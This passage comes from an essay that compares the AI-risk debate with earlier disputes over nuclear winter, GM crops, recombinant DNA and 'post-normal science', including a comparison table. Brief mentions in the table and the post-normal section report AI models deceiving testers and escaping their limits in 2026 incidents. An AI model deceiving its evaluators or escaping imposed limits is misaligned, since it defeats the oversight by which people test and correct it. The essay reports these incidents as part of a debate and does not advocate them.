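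The best-known critic was Edward Teller of the Livermore weapons laboratory, who called Sagan a "propagandizer". *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) recounts that Teller said there were too many uncertainties to know whether the cooling would happen, but didn't claim it was impossible. This looks a lot like the Marshall pattern, since Teller was an eminent physicist from a laboratory that gained from military spending, and he stressed doubt about a danger outside his own field.

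But Teller had a point about the uncertainties. The first model had only one dimension, height, left out climate feedbacks, and dealt poorly with rain washing smoke out of the air. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) reviewed the studies published up to 2020 and concluded that scientists still had not resolved the question.

A forecast of nuclear winter depends on a chain of estimates. The amount of soot that reaches the stratosphere is roughly the area burned, times the fuel per square kilometre, times the share of that fuel that burns, times the soot produced per tonne burned, times the share of the soot that rises high enough to escape the rain. If each of these five figures could be half or double the best guess, the highest result would be 1,024 times the lowest. Errors at different steps would usually cancel out to some extent, but modest disagreements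 about each step can still produce a very large disagreement about the total.

In 2018, scientists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory modelled a war between India and Pakistan and found no nuclear winter. An earlier team had simulated the same war with the same climate model and found that the world would cool by up to 1.6°C. According to Scouras and colleagues, the two teams differed mainly over how much there was to burn and whether a firestorm would develop, which would carry smoke much higher.

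Ross argues that for forty years, scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally expected severe cooling after a nuclear war, while those at the weapons laboratories have played it down. But the division isn't complete. A later team at Livermore, Teller's own laboratory, found a larger effect than Los Alamos had, though a shorter one than the earlier team had predicted. The alarmed side has had a sponsor too, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), whose grant funded many of the recent papers on famine and other effects of nuclear war.

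Congress ordered a new assessment in 2021, and the US nuclear weapons agency paid for it. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) also left the size of the cooling open. It describes uncertainty that "accumulates and propagates" along the whole path from the explosions to their effects on society. Teller had an interest in saying that nobody knew how large the cooling would be, but a panel of scientists still thought this was true four decades later. Government interest in the subject had faded long before the new assessment, mainly because the Cold War ended.

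The case for human extinction from AI has a similar chain of uncertain steps, but scientists know much more about the steps in nuclear winter. They can burn building materials and weigh the soot, or watch smoke rise from a forest fire. No experiment yet shows how a machine more capable than people would behave. Another difference is that weapons scientists tended to doubt nuclear winter, whereas many of the people most worried about AI work for the companies that build it.

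### When scientists and industry agree

Genetically modified (GM) crops contain genes that scientists have added or altered, for example so that maize makes its own insecticide. American farmers began planting them widely in 1996. Groups such as Greenpeace warned that the crops might be harmful to eat and that the new genes might spread to wild plants. A few scientists supported these groups. In 2012 the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini reported that rats fed on GM maize developed large tumours, but the journal retracted his paper the following year. He had used groups of only ten rats, from a strain that often develops tumours anyway.

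Scientific bodies have found genetically modified (GM) food safe. In 2010 the European Commission summed up 25 years of research by more than 500 independent groups and concluded that GM crops were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred ones. A committee of the US National Academies reported in 2016 that it had found no substantiated evidence that GM foods were less safe to eat. It was more critical of farming practice, calling herbicide-resistant weeds a major problem. The public was more doubtful. In surveys the Pew Research Center published in 2015, 88 percent of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science said GM foods were safe, compared with 37 percent of American adults.

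Monsanto, the largest seller of GM seeds, agreed with the scientists and had an obvious reason to. Emails released in 2015 showed that it had given $25,000 to a University of Florida scientist who defended GM crops in public. Organic food companies, meanwhile, had funded a prominent academic critic of GM crops. In 2016 a French team examined 672 papers on insect-resistant crops and found that 40 percent had industry ties. Those papers were more likely to reach conclusions that suited the companies.

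Public research done without Monsanto's money also found the food safe to eat. That is a good reason to think the company wasn't manufacturing doubt about a real danger, though the money alone might have suggested it was. The research didn't settle the politics, and the European Union approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004. Its farmers still grow very few, while American farmers use GM seed for most of their maize and soya.

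The industry that called GM crops safe was right, but sceptics of AI risk can't draw support from this case because there is no comparable evidence that advanced AI is safe. Scientists could test the crops by feeding them to animals, and hundreds of millions of people had eaten them for twenty years before the 2016 report. No assessment body has declared advanced AI safe, and neither have the leading AI companies, several of which say it is not safe.

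### Biologists who stopped their own work

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and they called the result recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in rodents, so other scientists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment.

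In July 1974 Berg and ten other researchers published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would link DNA from tumour viruses, or other animal viruses, to DNA that could multiply inside bacteria. The researchers admitted that their concern was based on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk". As far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

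About 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could restart with precautions. Riskier experiments would require better-sealed labs and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab. The US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued rules along these lines in 1976.

To test the fear directly, a team led by Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and exposed mice to them. They reported in 1979 that the virus was far less infectious in this form than on its own. By then the institutes had started to relax the rules, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special approval. James Watson later regretted signing the 1974 letter.

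The historian Susan Wright argued in 1986 that politics helped produce this new consensus. In her account, scientists began to agree that the danger was small at meetings in 1976 and 1977, before they had much evidence and while they feared that Congress would restrict their work. If she is right, they settled too early on a conclusion that suited them. The experiments and decades of safe use since then still support that conclusion for ordinary laboratory work.

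The 1974 letter is the closest precedent for AI researchers who warn about their own field, and some of them had it in mind. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI at Asilomar. But in a 2008 article in *Nature*, Berg doubted that the Asilomar approach would work as well for newer disputes, because most of the scientists in 1974 worked for public institutions and could speak freely, whereas many now worked for companies. The institutes could also enforce their rules by withholding grants, but that threat means little to a lab with billions of dollars from investors.

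### Post-normal science

In *Science for the Post-Normal Age* (1993), the philosophers Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz call science "post-normal" when "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent". In such disputes, governments have to act before scientists can give them an answer. The name plays on "normal science", the historian Thomas Kuhn's term for routine puzzle-solving.

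Funtowicz and Ravetz sort problems by how uncertain they are and how much depends on the decision. If both are low, standard methods are enough, as in a routine laboratory test. If either is moderate, the problem calls for professional judgement, like a surgeon's. If either is very high, it is post-normal. From this they draw several expectations about how such disputes will go:

- Honest experts will disagree. Two safety engineers who assess the same complicated plant would not be expected to produce the same model, so a disagreement does not show that somebody has bought one of them.
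- People will argue about the burden of proof, and especially about whether a lack of evidence of harm counts as evidence that there is no harm.
- Journalists, lawyers and the people affected will check the evidence alongside the specialists. This can improve it, as when residents noticed the pattern of symptoms that doctors later named Lyme disease.
- Governments may settle on a policy before the science is complete. Funtowicz and Ravetz give the example of lead in petrol, which people agreed was an unacceptable risk without conclusive evidence.

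More research won't necessarily end such a dispute either. The science-policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz told the International Science Council that research can produce "a profusion of truths", which people then use to support different values. The AI incidents of 2026 had this effect, since LeCun and Marks drew opposite lessons from the same escapes.

Critics worry that the label "post-normal" excuses weak evidence. The climate scientist Hans von Storch, who accepts that humans are warming the planet, argues in *Climate science as a social process* (2023) that post-normal conditions often lead scientists to put political usefulness ahead of rigorous method. An AI researcher's guess at the probability of extinction could gain authority in the same way if people thought the emergency was too urgent to ask how the researcher made the guess.

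Calling a science "post-normal" can also make strong evidence look weak. The NESS's *Is Climate Science “Post Normal” Science* (2025) responds to a writer who used the term to suggest that climate science does not rest on data. The term no longer fits the question of whether people have warmed the planet, though it may fit the question of whether to ban coal.

Funtowicz and Ravetz did want stricter checks on evidence. They complained that computer models used experts' guesses as data, and that researchers could compare these models only with others just as hard to test. But two of their four conditions for post-normal science are high stakes and urgent decisions, and many sceptics of catastrophic risk deny that AI meets them. The term fits the politics of AI well enough, since legislators face real deadlines and restricting AI could be very costly. It can't be used to show that the danger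 is urgent, because urgency is one of the conditions for using it.

### Six disputes side by side

The table applies the six features of the Marshall pattern to each dispute. The entries on dissenters, sponsors and doubt refer to the people who promoted the missile shield, played down nuclear winter, opposed GM crops or play down catastrophic AI risk. The recombinant DNA dispute has no real equivalent of these groups.

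| Feature | Climate | Missile shield | Nuclear winter | GM crops | Recombinant DNA | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists have settled a finding | Yes | Partly | No | Yes, on eating them | Not in 1974 | Partly. Models have deceived testers and escaped limits, but nobody has settled whether catastrophe will follow. |
| Eminent dissenters come from other fields | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | Mostly no. Klainerman is a mathematician, but LeCun and Jordan work in AI. |
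| A sponsor gains from delay | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes. AI investors funded a campaign against stricter laws, though Anthropic funded the other side. |
| The product is doubt | Yes | No, confidence | At first | Yes | No | Partly. Some sceptics stress uncertainty, but the paid campaigns mostly attacked people's motives or avoided the subject. |
| The press treats unequal sides as equal | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No, on catastrophe. Researchers disagree widely, so reporting both sides is accurate. |
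| Private knowledge contradicts public statements | Yes | Partly, on Parnas's word | Not shown | Not shown | No | Not shown. No internal document reveals it, and several lab leaders warn of the danger in public. |

The dispute over AI risk most resembles the one over nuclear winter in its press coverage and in how much scientists have settled. In both cases, they have established some of the early steps, but not that those steps would end in disaster.

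Prominent doubters of AI risk are more like the doubters in the dispute over the missile shield's software, where computer scientists disagreed about computer science. The accusations in that dispute were also the most similar to those over AI, since one side accused its opponents of wanting money and the other accused its opponents of serving a political cause. The dispute over GM crops is the best match on funding, because businesses paid for advocates on both sides. The dispute over recombinant DNA is the closest match in what people did with private knowledge, because those who were worried published their concerns themselves.

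None of the four disputes was about something that changes as quickly as AI. A strain of maize or a monkey virus stayed the same throughout the dispute, and smoke still rises the way it did in 1983. The designs for the missile shield did change, but they never got far beyond research. AI companies replace their best models every few months, so by the time a careful safety study is published, few people may still use the system it describes.

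The position of some AI companies is also new, because their leaders warn of catastrophe while the companies keep training more powerful models. Monsanto did not warn that its maize might wipe out humanity, and the weapons laboratories did not campaign about nuclear winter. Berg and his colleagues did warn about their own work, but they stopped the experiments that worried them until they had agreed on precautions.
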